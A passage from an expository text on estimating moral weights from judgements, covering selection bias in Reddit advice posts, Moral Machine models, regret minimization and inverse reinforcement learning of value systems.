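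### Selection by doubt

People seldom ask strangers whether they were wrong when they already know the answer. Gordon's *How 'Am I the Asshole?' became the internet's most profound query* quotes the forum's description, which invites people to settle "an argument that's been bothering you". Someone who ruined a friend's wedding by calling an ambulance for a guest is probably more likely to ask than someone who ruined it out of spite. Serious harms therefore tend to reach the forum only when there is also a serious excuse.

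Posting only doubtful cases can hide a weight completely. In a simple example, each case has a harm score of 1, 2 or 3 and an excuse score from 0 to 4, with every combination equally common. Blame is harm minus excuse, which is the basic model with a weight of 1 on harm, −1 on excuse and a baseline of zero. People post a case only when its harm and excuse scores differ by at most 1.

| Harm | Average blame, all cases | Rate, all cases | Average blame, posted cases | Rate, posted cases |
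|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 33% | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | +1 | 67% | 0 | 50% |

When harm is 3, people post only if the excuse is 2, 3 or 4, which makes blame 1, 0 or −1. When harm is 1, they post only if the excuse is 0, 1 or 2, which gives the same blame values. A researcher who scored only harm would find that posts with harm 3 get the same average verdict as posts with harm 1, and would conclude that harm doesn't matter, even though these judges give every unit of harm its full weight.

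The researcher could recover the weight by scoring both harm and excuses. Among posts with an excuse score of 2, the probability of blame rises from 27% to 50% to 73% as the harm score rises from 1 to 2 to 3. But Yudkin and colleagues' 29 types cover only things a person may have done wrong, not excuses.

Statisticians call this collider bias. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) illustrates it with two coins and a bell that rings if either lands heads. The tosses are independent, but anyone who hears the bell and sees one tail knows the other coin is heads. Similarly, harm and excuse are unrelated in the imaginary population but rise together among the posts. Munafò and colleagues warn that this bias can weaken a real association, strengthen it, or create one where none exists, so researchers can't assume that selection makes their estimates too small.

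Legal scholars have studied a similar problem since 1984, when George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued that cases that go to trial are not a random sample of disputes. In their model, the two sides usually settle when they can predict the result, so most cases that reach trial are close. If the sides have equal amounts at stake and predict outcomes very accurately, plaintiffs win about half of trials whether the law is strict or lenient. We then can't infer how strict the law is from the win rate, just as we can't infer the weight of harm from the 50% in the table.

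In practice, selection is weaker than that. Klerman and Lee report in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* that most studies find win rates other than 50%. They put the US settlement rate at around two-thirds, far below the 99% that Priest and Klein assumed, and argue that trial results can still reveal something about the legal standard.

Selection on AITA is probably partial too. People also post to vent or to win an argument, and one moderator told Gordon that some posters are "real assholes but seemingly oblivious". If people in the imaginary population posted clear cases half as often as doubtful ones, instead of never, commenters would blame 40% of posters at harm 1 and 60% at harm 3. Harm would then seem to matter less than it does, but its effect would still be visible.

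The doubt that leads people to post may also have different sources for different types, which would distort comparisons between them. Yudkin and colleagues suggest that the low rate for relational omission means people worry more than they need to about refusing others. But a refusal often leaves someone angry, and that person's complaints may be enough to make a blameless person post. Nobody complains about a lie they haven't discovered, so the liar may post only out of guilt. The gap in condemnation rates between refusals and lies could therefore partly reflect what prompts people to post.

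The American survey can't correct for any of this because it collected experiences that had worried people, so it too selected cases that people had doubts about. Its agreement with AITA is evidence that the forum's users aren't unusual, but not that either sample represents everything people do to each other.

Verdicts on AITA are hard to predict from the text, as we would expect if many posts are close calls. In *Explainable Patterns for Distinction and Prediction of Moral Judgement on Reddit*, Stagkos Efstathiadis, Paulino-Passos and Toni (2022) trained a language model on 97,000 posts, about 75% of which had an official verdict of not at fault. The model predicted the verdict correctly 62% of the time, so always answering "not at fault" would have done better. It also scored 62% on a test set with equal numbers of both verdicts, where guessing gets 50%. This is weak evidence for selection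 by doubt because the verdicts are noisy and the model, an early one, could process only the beginning of long posts.

### Different relationships, different dilemmas

Yudkin and colleagues also found that the kinds of dilemma people report depend on who else is involved. They searched the posts for phrases such as "my mother" and "my boss", and identified 41 types of relationship in 298,632 posts. Dilemmas involving boyfriends were more often about cheating or something the poster had expected of the boyfriend, while those involving mothers were more often about reporting someone to an authority or failing to do what the mother expected.

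A separate group of 100 people rated how close each relationship usually is. All four types of conflict over what people in a relationship may do or expect of each other were more common in close relationships, while rudeness, breaking social norms in public and reporting people to authorities were more common in distant ones. The search counted any mention of a relationship, so a quarrel with a neighbour could count as a dilemma about a mother if the poster mentioned her. Such errors are unlikely to explain a pattern this broad.

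These results reflect how often each type of dilemma occurs, not how people judge it. The weights could be the same in every relationship. For example, the judges who care more about harm than dishonesty blame 50% of harmless lies and 62% of honest harms, whoever is involved. If harmless lies make up 60% of the posts about boyfriends and 20% of the posts about mothers, and honest harms make up the rest, the different mix of posts alone will lead these judges to blame 55% of posters in the first group and 60% in the second.

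Severity can also vary with the relationship. In Chen and colleagues' sample, dilemmas affecting strangers never scored above 5 for severity, while those affecting family members covered the whole scale from 1 to 7. If commenters blamed people more for lying to relatives than to strangers, the reason might be that the lies to relatives did more damage. To show that the weights themselves change with the relationship, researchers need verdicts on the same act, with the same consequences, in different relationships.

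## Weights fitted to choices in the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine, a website built by MIT researchers, asked visitors whom a self-driving car should kill when its brakes fail. These choices are very different from advice letters, but they provide the clearest example of fitting moral weights because the designers controlled what each dilemma contained. In forum posts, lies and harms are already mixed together, so researchers have to separate them afterwards.

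### What the website asked

Each session had 13 dilemmas in which a car could stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The designers chose the members of each group from 20 characters, including a girl, an old man, a female doctor, a criminal and a dog. Some dilemmas required a choice between passengers and pedestrians, and the pedestrians could be crossing legally, illegally or without a signal. The site collected about 40 million decisions from more than 200 countries.

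According to *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), the dilemmas cover almost every combination of these features. Many of them contrast the two groups mainly on one feature, such as age, while the signal and the car's course vary separately. So if visitors save young people more often than old people, the reason can't be that the old people were more often crossing illegally. A difference between the forum's condemnation rates for lying and harming, however, could come from other features of the posts. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual measure for the dilemmas, the average marginal component effect, which is the average change in the probability of a choice when one factor changes and the others stay the same.

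Researchers need weights, not just average effects, to predict what people will choose when several factors conflict, for example when two old people are crossing legally and one child is crossing illegally.

### Weights on principles instead of people

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues based their model of these choices on a theory of how children learn morality. A child sees adults make decisions about particular people, but later has to make decisions about new people. Learning a separate value for each known person would not help with this, so Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues put the weights on six general principles: concern for oneself, for kin, for one's own group, for everyone, for people with whom one exchanges favours, and for members of a wider cooperative community.

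The value one person places on another's welfare is the sum of the weights on the principles that apply to the pair. Suppose someone has weights of 0.3 for kin, 0.2 for members of the same group and 0.1 for everyone. A cousin in the same group counts for 0.6 and an unrelated outsider for 0.1, so this person would rather give the cousin one unit of welfare than give the outsider five. The same weights also determine how much a newly discovered cousin should count.

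A learner infers weights from decisions using Bayes' rule. It starts with a probability for each possible set of weights, then raises the probability of those that would have made the observed decisions most likely. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' simulated learner was given the family relationships but had to infer who exchanged favours. It quickly identified the members of the cooperative community, but took longer and made more mistakes when identifying which pairs exchanged favours.

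The learner also assumed that members of a group have similar weights, and estimated each group's average along with the weights of its members. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues expect such similarity because they think people move their own weights towards those of people they care about. They suggest that people also adjust their weights when they grow fond of someone to whom they had given too little weight, such as a member of another group. All of this is theory and simulation, and the simulated agents made decisions by the rule that the learner assumed. The learner's success therefore shows only that weights can be recovered if the theory is right.

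### From characters to a probability

Kim and colleagues applied the approach to real choices, using features of the characters instead of ties between people. Their model converts a dilemma into a probability in three steps.

1. Count the survivors. Each outcome becomes a list of 24 numbers, which record how many of each character survive and details such as how many of them are crossing on red.
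2. Convert characters into features. A grid of 18 rows and 24 columns has a 1 wherever a character has a feature and a 0 elsewhere. A female doctor counts once towards "female" and once towards "doctor", and two old men and an old woman give a score of 3 for "old".
3. Apply the respondent's weights. As in the basic model, the weighted scores add up to a value for each outcome, and the logistic function turns the value of swerving minus the value of staying into the probability of swerving.

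Suppose an invented respondent gives each human life a weight of 1.0, adds 0.4 for a doctor, and subtracts 0.4 for an old person and 0.3 for someone crossing on red. Swerving would save two old men who are crossing on red and kill the car's passenger, a doctor. The men are worth 0.3 each, or 0.6 together, and the doctor is worth 1.4. The difference is −0.8, so the respondent swerves 31% of the time. If the men were crossing on green, they would be worth 1.2 together and the respondent would swerve 45% of the time.

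Using features makes each answer more informative, because a choice about an old man is also evidence about old women. This assumes that age matters equally for men and women.

### Borrowing from the group

Thirteen answers are too few to estimate 18 weights for one person. Kim and colleagues therefore use a hierarchical Bayesian model, which treats each person's weights as a draw from a normal distribution around their group's average. The model estimates the group average, the spread around it and the individual weights together.

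Suppose, in a simplified example with one weight, that a group's average weight for youth is 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.3. One member's own answers point to a weight of −0.2, with a standard error of 0.9. The model averages the two figures in proportion to their precision, which is one divided by the square of the standard deviation or standard error. The group average therefore gets nine times as much influence as the person's answers, and the estimate is 0.7. If the person gave nine times as many answers and they still pointed to −0.2, the standard error would fall to 0.3 and the estimate would be 0.3, halfway between the two figures. The more questions a person answers, the less the group average affects their estimated weight.

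The model also estimates which weights are correlated across people. If people who strongly favour infants usually favour pregnant women too, a respondent who favours infants will get a higher estimated weight for pregnant women, even if that respondent never had to decide about one. Kim and colleagues illustrated the method with 1,287 answers from 99 Danish respondents, estimating average weights for the group and individual weights that varied noticeably from person to person.

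The researchers tested the model on the first 13 answers from each of 10,000 randomly chosen respondents. They drew samples of 4 to 128 people, fitted the weights to each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five. They compared the full model with three simpler ones. The first used the same weights on the characters for everybody, the second used the same weights on the features for everybody, and the third used separate weights on the features for each person, without any link to a group.

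The full model predicted best, and its accuracy rose as the sample grew. Shared weights on features did better than shared weights on characters. Weights fitted to each person separately didn't improve with a larger sample, because they didn't draw on other people's answers. Kim and colleagues treated each sample as one group regardless of nationality, so the test supports using other users' answers to estimate a person's weights, but doesn't show that knowing the person's country helps.

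Response times, which Kim and colleagues hadn't used to fit the weights, gave the model some independent support. Among 1,727 American respondents, people took longer over dilemmas for which the model's prediction was close to 50%, so the model had apparently identified choices that people found hard.

The normal distribution is a strong assumption. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* (2020) reports a test on simulated respondents whose true weights were known. The hierarchical method always beat a method that used only each person's own answers, but when the weights in the population were skewed, a neural network that ignored individual differences did better. The assumption could also fail on a forum where half the users never excuse a lie and the other half usually do. The model would then pull its estimates for people who vote rarely towards a middle position that hardly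 anyone holds.

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) uses a Bradley–Terry model to fit one set of 24 weights to each of 137 countries, rather than to each individual. This gives plenty of data for each set but pools the choices of everyone in a country.

### Finding features that the model lacks

Kim and colleagues chose their features in advance, so the model would have no weight for anything else people cared about. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) proposes a way to find such missing features in very large datasets.

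In a large dataset, the dilemmas where the simple model's predictions are furthest from people's choices are often flukes. In the worst case, 99.4% of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans instead of a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% of people made that choice. The model predicted 11.5%, which was probably much closer to the truth than the recorded 99.4%.

Agrawal and colleagues therefore compare the simple model with a neural network trained on the same data. Let f be the true share of people who would make a choice, y the recorded share and g the simple model's prediction. If the records contain random noise with variance σ², then:

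average of (y − g)² = average of (f − g)² + σ²

The first term on the right is the simple model's real error, and the second is noise that no model could predict. Comparing g with the network's prediction instead of y removes the noise but adds the network's own errors. With enough data, the network's errors become smaller than the noise, and comparing g with the network then shows g's real error more accurately than comparing it with y. The "regret" in the method's name refers to mistakes on choices that were predictable.

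They applied the method to 15.2 million decisions about which of two groups of pedestrians to save. The simple model had 22 weights: one for each character, one for making the car swerve and one for the crossing signal. The network had more than 3,000 parameters. They fitted both models to about 80% of the dilemmas and tested their predictions on the rest.

The largest disagreements involved humans crossing illegally and animals crossing legally. An earlier version of the work, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths's *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), includes a dilemma in which the car is heading for a pregnant woman crossing illegally and can swerve into a cat. 78% of people saved the woman. The network predicted 80%, but the simple model predicted 41%, because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally together outweighed the extra value it gave the woman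 over the cat. The researchers concluded that people put humans before animals almost regardless of the crossing signal, so they added a feature for dilemmas that set humans against animals and refitted the weights.

Age showed a similar pattern. When the car was heading for a man and could hit a boy instead, 11% of people saved the man, while the simple model predicted 42%. The website's designers had built six contrasts into the dilemmas without telling visitors, including humans against animals and old against young. Agrawal and colleagues added all six to the model. In later rounds, they added contrasts the designers hadn't planned, such as pregnant women against other people, and then combinations of the contrasts with the signal and the car's course.

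| Model | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Swerving and crossing signal only | 63.0% |
| Characters only | 71.9% |
| Characters, swerving and signal | 75.6% |
| Round 1: six contrasts added | 76.0% |
| Round 2: more contrasts | 76.4% |
| Round 3: two-way combinations | 76.4% |
| Round 4: three-way combinations | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

After four rounds, the weighted model matched the network. The overall gain was only 1.2 percentage points, but the original model was wrong about what most people would choose in whole classes of dilemma. There was also little room for improvement. Because people disagree, even a table of the majority's choice in every dilemma would be right only 80.4% of the time. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (2026), a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, reached a similar accuracy of 77% on Moral Machine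 scenarios.

An automated search did less well, reaching 75.8%. Agrawal and colleagues started with every two-way and three-way combination of the original features and used a statistical procedure to discard those that didn't help. A contrast such as humans against animals depends on about 20 of the original features at once, so two-way and three-way combinations can't express it.

Patterns found by searching through errors may be accidental, so Agrawal and colleagues tested three of their findings on about 2,000 new online participants, with predictions registered beforehand. In choices between a human and a dog, participants saved a criminal 63% to 78% of the time, depending on the situation, and other people 79% to 91%. The data also suggested that people treat a missing signal differently depending on who is in front of the car. The new participants treated a man or a large person almost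 as if they were crossing illegally, but gave a woman or an athlete the benefit of the doubt.

The remaining finding is less secure. In the website's data, children who crossed illegally lost some sympathy if an adult was with them. Three of the four predicted differences were statistically significant in the experiment, but the paper's table shows participants saving the children more often when an adult was present. Either the table's columns are swapped or the effect went the other way.

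The added features also changed what the other weights mean. In the final model, a man has a weight of 0.339 and a dog 0.333, an exchange rate of about one to one, but a separate feature for humans against animals, with a weight of 1.034, accounts for much of the difference in how people value them. In the model from the automated search, which has no such feature, a man has a weight of 0.692 and a dog 0.152, or about 4.6 to one. The two models differ by only one point in accuracy. An exchange rate therefore means little without the model's full list of features.

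### What carries over to letters

Hierarchical weights could be useful on r/AmItheAsshole (AITA), where a researcher could use the rest of the forum's votes to help estimate the weights of a commenter who has cast only a few. Dear Abby has had only two main columnists, so there is no large group of people to draw on, but a researcher could treat each decade of replies as a group member and use the other decades to help estimate the weights for decades with few replies.

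Scientific regret minimization is harder to apply to advice-column judgements. In the earlier version of the work, the network outperformed the simple models only when it was trained on more than about 100,000 decisions, and each dilemma could be described with just 42 numbers. Blakeley's Dear Abby collection has about 24,000 columns, and each letter is far more complicated than those dilemmas. AITA has enough posts, but the method also needs a network that predicts verdicts well, and the language models researchers tried between 2020 and 2022 did not predict them well.

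In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) suggest a way round the shortage of data. They replaced the specially trained network with Centaur, a model already trained on many psychology experiments, and had a language model rewrite the simple model wherever Centaur predicted choices better. Within five rounds, the rewritten models came close to Centaur's performance, and the best one matched it. The task was to choose between products using expert ratings, so we don't know whether this would work for moral verdicts.

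The biggest obstacle is that letters don't come with dimension scores. The number of old people in a Moral Machine dilemma is given, but someone has to judge how serious the lie was in the letter about the sister's novel and whether it harmed her, and two careful readers may disagree. Letter writers also don't vary dishonesty and harm independently, and when dimensions rise and fall together, their weights are difficult to tell apart. Finally, letters are rarely similar enough for the kind of check that exposed the fluke about the dog and three cats.

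The Moral Machine website also showed both outcomes of each choice, while letters to advice columns leave out options the writer never considered. The fitted weights concern ages, occupations and pets, not honesty or loyalty. Kim and colleagues suggest testing whether principles learned from one kind of dilemma predict choices in another.

In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) had a language model list reasons for choosing each of two actions in written everyday dilemmas, then condense the reasons into ten dimensions, such as moral integrity, social harmony and privacy. The language model compared pairs of actions on each dimension, and a Bradley–Terry model turned the comparisons into scores. The researchers then found directions in a numerical representation of the text that matched the scores, and used those directions to fit ten weights to each participant's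 20 choices.

On choices left out of the fitting, these weights were 8.1 percentage points more accurate than weights on ten random directions. Accuracy rose another 4.5 points when other participants could see what the model had inferred from each choice and reject the inferences they thought were wrong. This is good evidence that a language model can find useful dimensions in text that nobody designed around them. But the same model proposed and scored the dimensions, and Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't check its list against an independent one, so the list could be missing a consideration that mattered to the participants.

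## Learning value systems by inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) fits weights to a person's whole sequence of actions, on the assumption that the person was planning ahead. Each Moral Machine scenario involves a single choice, whether the car swerves or stays on course, but most real choices lead to further choices. Someone who tells a small lie to get through a family dinner and admits it the next morning may care a great deal about honesty, but a preference model that scores only the lie would count it as evidence that they care little about it.

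### Reading values from plans

IRL describes behaviour as a path through situations, or states. In each state the agent takes an action, which leads to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. Each step earns a reward, and later rewards usually count less towards the total. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. To find the reward function behind a policy, the researcher must know the states, the available actions and where each action can lead. The researcher also has to solve the planning problem again for each candidate reward function, so IRL takes far more computation than fitting a logistic model.

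Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, contrast IRL with imitation learning, in which a program copies what people usually do in each state and assumes nothing about their aims. Copying is little help when circumstances change, but a program with a reward function can make a new plan. Their example comes from economics, where researchers use similar methods. Denmark had taxed new cars heavily for so long that past data couldn't show what a lower tax would do, but economists who had estimated what Danes wanted from a car could calculate the effect. The largest published use of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where engineers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%.

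IRL can mistake a false belief for a preference, as with the shopper who may have misread the can. If a driver takes a slow road because of a false report of an accident on the fast one, IRL could wrongly infer that the driver dislikes speed.

### Separating what a value means from how much it counts

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, whose example of two driving routes appeared earlier, use IRL to find the weights on named values. Their model is a multi-objective decision process, in which each step earns a separate reward for each value. Driving down a street earns one score for efficiency and another for sustainability, and a trip's score on each value is the sum over its streets. The value grounding function assigns these scores, and so defines what each value means in that setting. A value system is an agent's ranking of all possible trips, which the model represents with non-negative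 value weights that add up to 1. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that everyone shares roughly the same grounding and differs only in their weights.

The method first learns the grounding, which is hard to infer from behaviour alone. If someone always picks option a over b and c, we learn that a is best but not whether b is better than c. The researchers therefore use comparisons of pairs of trips on one value at a time. Each comparison is a number between 0 and 1 that shows, for example, how much more comfortable one trip is than the other. A neural network learns scores that reproduce these numbers. The comparisons need to be numerical because the next stage trades amounts of comfort against amounts of fuel. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if a chain of comparisons links all the trips and the network fits them perfectly, the learned scores differ from the true ones only by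 a constant, which cancels when two trips are compared. People can't give such precise numbers, so the researchers suggest asking them to rate each trip on a scale and converting the ratings.

The second stage uses IRL to find an agent's weights.

1. Start with arbitrary weights and work out how a planner with those weights would behave.
2. Count how often this planner would take each action in each state, and compare the counts with those of the real agent.
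3. Change the weights to reduce the difference, and repeat until the counts match.

If the real driver uses motorways more often than the planner does, for example, the weights on whatever motorways provide go up.

### Firefighters and drivers

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method on two simulations. In the first, a firefighter in a burning high-rise chooses between actions such as evacuating people and preparing equipment. The 1,200 states differ in details such as the intensity of the fire and the firefighter's health. The two values are professionalism (following good practice) and proximity (saving lives at all costs). The researchers simulated six firefighters, with weights ranging from all proximity to all professionalism. The learned weights were within 0.002 of the true ones and gave the correct order for more than 99% of random pairs of action sequences.

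The second simulation, Roadworld, has ten drivers on 714 road segments from Shanghai, and three values: sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The learned policies chose the same routes as the drivers, apart from ties, but some of the weights were wrong. The table shows the weights for four drivers, in the order sustainability, comfort, efficiency.

| True weights | Learned weights | Pairs of routes ranked correctly |
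|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 99% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 98% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.34, 0.35, 0.31 | 98% |

The second driver doesn't care about sustainability, but the learned weights give it 15% of the total. This driver also values efficiency twice as much as comfort, while the learned ratio is about 1.1. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues explain that faster roads also use less fuel, so a driver who wants to save time and a driver who wants to save fuel often take the same route. A model can therefore predict behaviour perfectly and still have the wrong trade-off weights.

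The firefighters were probably also easier to learn from because they took better actions more often, but not always, so the frequency of each action showed how much better it was than the others. The drivers always took the best route, which showed only that it was the best. Vote shares on r/AmItheAsshole can similarly show how close a case was, which a columnist's single reply can't.

Real data would be harder to learn from. The second stage had access to each agent's exact policy, whereas a researcher would have to estimate it from a limited number of trips. The simulated agents also added up their values with fixed weights, which real people might not do. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues mention a driver who usually prefers efficiency but switches to sustainability in densely populated areas, and leave such context-dependent weights to future work.

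In a follow-up, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) group agents with similar weights. Their method assigns each agent to the group whose weights best predict that agent's comparisons, re-estimates each group's weights, and repeats. In a firefighter simulation with five value systems, it found four groups in eight of ten runs and five in the other two, and it predicted 97% of the agents' comparisons. In a driving simulation with 14 value systems, it found only four to six groups but still predicted 91%. Grouping people this way could suit a forum whose users are split into opposing camps.

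### Narrowing the weights with questions

The earlier *MORAL* (Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2022) starts from demonstrators who behave differently instead of from a list of values. It uses IRL to learn a separate reward function from each demonstrator, then looks for the best weights on those functions. A person chooses the better of two sequences of actions, and the method uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each possible set of weights.

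In the running example, suppose the harm weight is 1.0 and the dishonesty weight is equally likely to be 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5. Someone says that a lie with a dishonesty score of 1 is worse than a truth with a harm score of 1. This answer changes the probabilities of the three dishonesty weights from 33% each to 25%, 33% and 41%. If both scores had been 3, the same answer would have changed them to 12%, 33% and 55%. Some questions are therefore much more informative than others, and MORAL picks those for which either answer would make some weights much less likely.

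In one simulation, a program had 75 steps in which to rescue six people and fight a fire. Peschl and colleagues wrote the reward for fighting the fire by hand, and used IRL to learn the reward for rescuing people from 50 demonstrations. The answers to the questions also came from a program, which always favoured saving more people and used time on the fire only to break ties. After 25 questions, the program in the simulation saved 5.76 people on average and spent 40 steps on the fire. A rival method that learned a single reward function from 1,000 comparisons saved 5.62 people but spent only 12 steps on the fire. The comparison is a little unfair to the rival, which had neither the demonstrations nor the handwritten reward.

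In another simulation, one demonstrator helped people and the other cleaned floors, but both avoided breaking vases. Peschl and colleagues then answered the program's questions by always favouring breaking more vases. The program still broke fewer as training went on, because both learned reward functions penalised breakage and no mixture of them with positive weights could reward it. This protects against malicious answers only if the demonstrators behaved well, and no answers could correct a fault that all the demonstrators shared.

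MORAL's results matched the intended priorities much less closely when 10% of the answers were random. Even so, well-chosen questions with 30% random answers did slightly better than randomly chosen questions with perfect answers. Real people's errors would probably be harder to handle than random ones.

MORAL's weights also differ from the weights on honesty and harm because they apply to demonstrators. If the demonstrators were Dorothy Dix and Dear Abby, the weights would show how far to follow each columnist. How each columnist trades honesty against kindness would remain implicit in a learned reward function.

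### Keeping norms separate

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, argue against representing norms as a reward function. A reward that depends only on the current state can't express a norm about timing, such as keeping a promise made last week. Reward functions are also hard to interpret and may not work in new settings. When a person's norms conflict, ordinary IRL produces a single reward function that may hide a compromise between them.

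In one approach, each norm is a logical formula with terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until", as in "Don't reveal the secret until your friend has told her parents". The penalty for violating a norm is the smallest number of time steps that would have to be deleted from the record of the agent's behaviour for the rest to obey the norm, with later steps counting for less. Someone who should never shout, but shouts in three steps out of ten, has a penalty of at most three. The agent multiplies each penalty by the norm's weight and tries to keep the total low. The algorithm looks for the weights that best explain the agent's behaviour when norms conflict.

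Kasenberg and Scheutz tested this on a grid of three by three cells. A simulated agent starts in the bottom-left corner, wants to spend its time in the top-left corner, and wants to avoid the cell in between. Its route depends on how much more weight it gives to avoiding the bad cell than to being in the good one:

| Ratio of the weights | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Below 1.82 | Goes straight through the bad cell |
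| 1.82 to 9.5 | Goes through the centre |
| 9.5 to 14 | Goes round the far side |
| Above 14 | Gives up on the good cell |

The researchers tried one set of weights from each row. In the first three cases, the learned weights fell in the correct range and produced the correct policy, but they could be far from the true values. For an agent that gave both norms a weight of 0.5, the algorithm learned weights of 0.67 for the good cell and 0.33 for the bad one, because every ratio below 1.82 leads to the same route. In the fourth case, the algorithm gave some weight to a norm the agent didn't have, and the policy was wrong in some cells.

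These priorities still determine how violations of one norm trade off against violations of another. If the weights are 0.25 and 0.75, one step in the bad cell counts as much as three steps outside the good one, so enough minor violations can outweigh a serious one. The advantage is that each norm stays readable and can refer to the past. An ordinary reward function could also account for a promise, but only if the researcher included the promise in the state description.

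The method would be difficult to apply to letters because someone has to write the norms in advance, and the running time grows exponentially with the number of norms. Kasenberg and Scheutz also doubt that the badness of violating a real moral norm depends mainly on how long the violation lasts. For example, a lie that takes a few seconds may do more damage than an hour of rudeness.

### Values learned from people playing a game

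All of these tests used simulated agents, but *Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied IRL to real people. In the study, 300 Americans, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino, played a game in which they cooked onion soup. A second cook, secretly controlled by a computer, had to walk much further for onions. Participants could pass this cook an onion, but doing so took time they could have spent on their own soup. In the first round, Latino participants shared 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14.

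Oliveira and colleagues fitted one reward function to each group, using 2,958 short sequences that each ran from a participant picking up an onion to putting it in the pot or giving it away. On a scale where having onions in one's own pot is worth 1, the other cook having an onion was worth 0.27 to the Latino group and 0.08 to the White group. These values give an exchange rate between helping oneself and helping someone else, without participants having to state it.

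The difference may not be cultural. The White group was 78% women and the Latino group 52%, and Oliveira and colleagues report that gender and political leaning may also have influenced how people played. Sharing also varied a lot within each group, so a group's reward function describes any one member poorly.

The researchers then used the learned values in a simulated task about giving away money, and the agent trained on Latino participants' data donated more often. The researchers had chosen by hand to treat money as the equivalent of onions, and no human participants did the donation task. The result therefore shows that a program can reuse the values, but not that people's values stay the same across settings.

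### What an advice column would have to supply

No study seems to have run IRL on advice-column text from start to finish. Comparing a column with Roadworld shows what is missing.

| What IRL needs | Roadworld | Advice column |
|---|---|---|
| State | The driver's current road | The situation in the letter |
| Available actions | The roads leading off it | The options, many of them unstated |
| Chosen action | The next road | The columnist's advice |
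| Where actions lead | The map | Guesses about what would happen |
| Scores on each value | Fuel, comfort and time | Ratings of dishonesty, harm and so on |

A verdict gives a comparison rather than an action, so a researcher would have to list the alternatives the letter leaves out and score each one.

Even the actions need some preparation. For *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023), researchers took 50 descriptions from an existing collection of moral situations and rewrote them by hand as things a program could do, such as "Pick up illegal items at the post office." They used people's ratings of the actions as rewards, which avoided the harder problem of working out the rewards from people's choices. The program made only one choice at a time.

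Leaving out later consequences can badly distort the weights. Suppose a columnist has a dishonesty weight of 0.5 and a harm weight of 1.0, and is deciding what to say about the sister's novel. The truth would do 1 unit of harm. The lie would do no harm today, but the columnist sees a 50% chance that the sister will send the book to publishers and suffer 2 units of harm from the rejections. The lie's penalty is 0.5 for dishonesty plus 1.0 for expected harm, or 1.5, and the truth's penalty is 1.0. With a logistic choice rule, the columnist recommends the truth 62% of the time. If a researcher knows the harm weight from other letters but counts only today's consequences, they will estimate the dishonesty weight as 1.5, three times the true value. IRL could recover the 0.5, but only if the researcher knew what the columnist expected the publishers to do.

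When there are no later consequences to consider, IRL reduces to the preference model, and a little algebra shows why. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, give the standard rule for the probability of an action a:

P(a) = e^(r(a) + γv(a)) / Σ e^(r(a′) + γv(a′))

Here r(a) is the immediate reward, v(a) is the expected value of everything that follows, and γ is the discount on the future. The sum covers every available action a′. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves that the same form results if the agent always picks the option that looks best, but a particular kind of random noise affects how good each option looks.

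With a single decision, γ is 0 and the terms for the future disappear. A judge who gives a verdict has two actions, "at fault" and "not at fault". Only the difference between their rewards matters, so we can set the reward for "not at fault" to 0 and the reward for "at fault" to z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …:

P(at fault) = e^z / (e^z + e^0) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

This is exactly the logistic model for verdicts. If the choice is between two pieces of advice, the same step gives the Bradley–Terry model.

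IRL could help when the advice is a plan. "Talk to her first, and move out only if nothing changes" is a small policy, because it covers what to do in two states. It suggests that the columnist values the relationship enough to risk another bad month, which "move out" alone would not show. To turn this into a weight, a researcher would need to estimate how likely the talk is to work and how bad the month would be. They would also have to choose the discount factor γ because, as van der Laan and colleagues note, choices don't reveal it without further assumptions.

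## Fifteen dimensions weighted person by person

Clearer Thinking, an organisation that makes free online tools for examining one's own beliefs and decisions, studied 359 people in the United States and fitted a separate model to each person instead of pooling them. Over and Greenberg (2025) summarise the results in *How To Understand Your Morality, Using Data*. For most people, about eight of the study's 15 moral dimensions were enough to predict their judgements, and these dimensions differed from person to person.

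### From 38 principles to 15 dimensions

Over and Greenberg began with 38 principles that someone might cite to explain why an act is wrong, such as dishonesty, illegality and disrespect for authority. They also wrote 323 short scenarios. In one, a person borrows money from a friend and promises to repay it in 30 days, knowing that it will take 90. Two language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, scored every scenario on every principle. A human settled the larger differences between their scores, and a team that reviewed the scores found that only one principle, impurity, needed changes.

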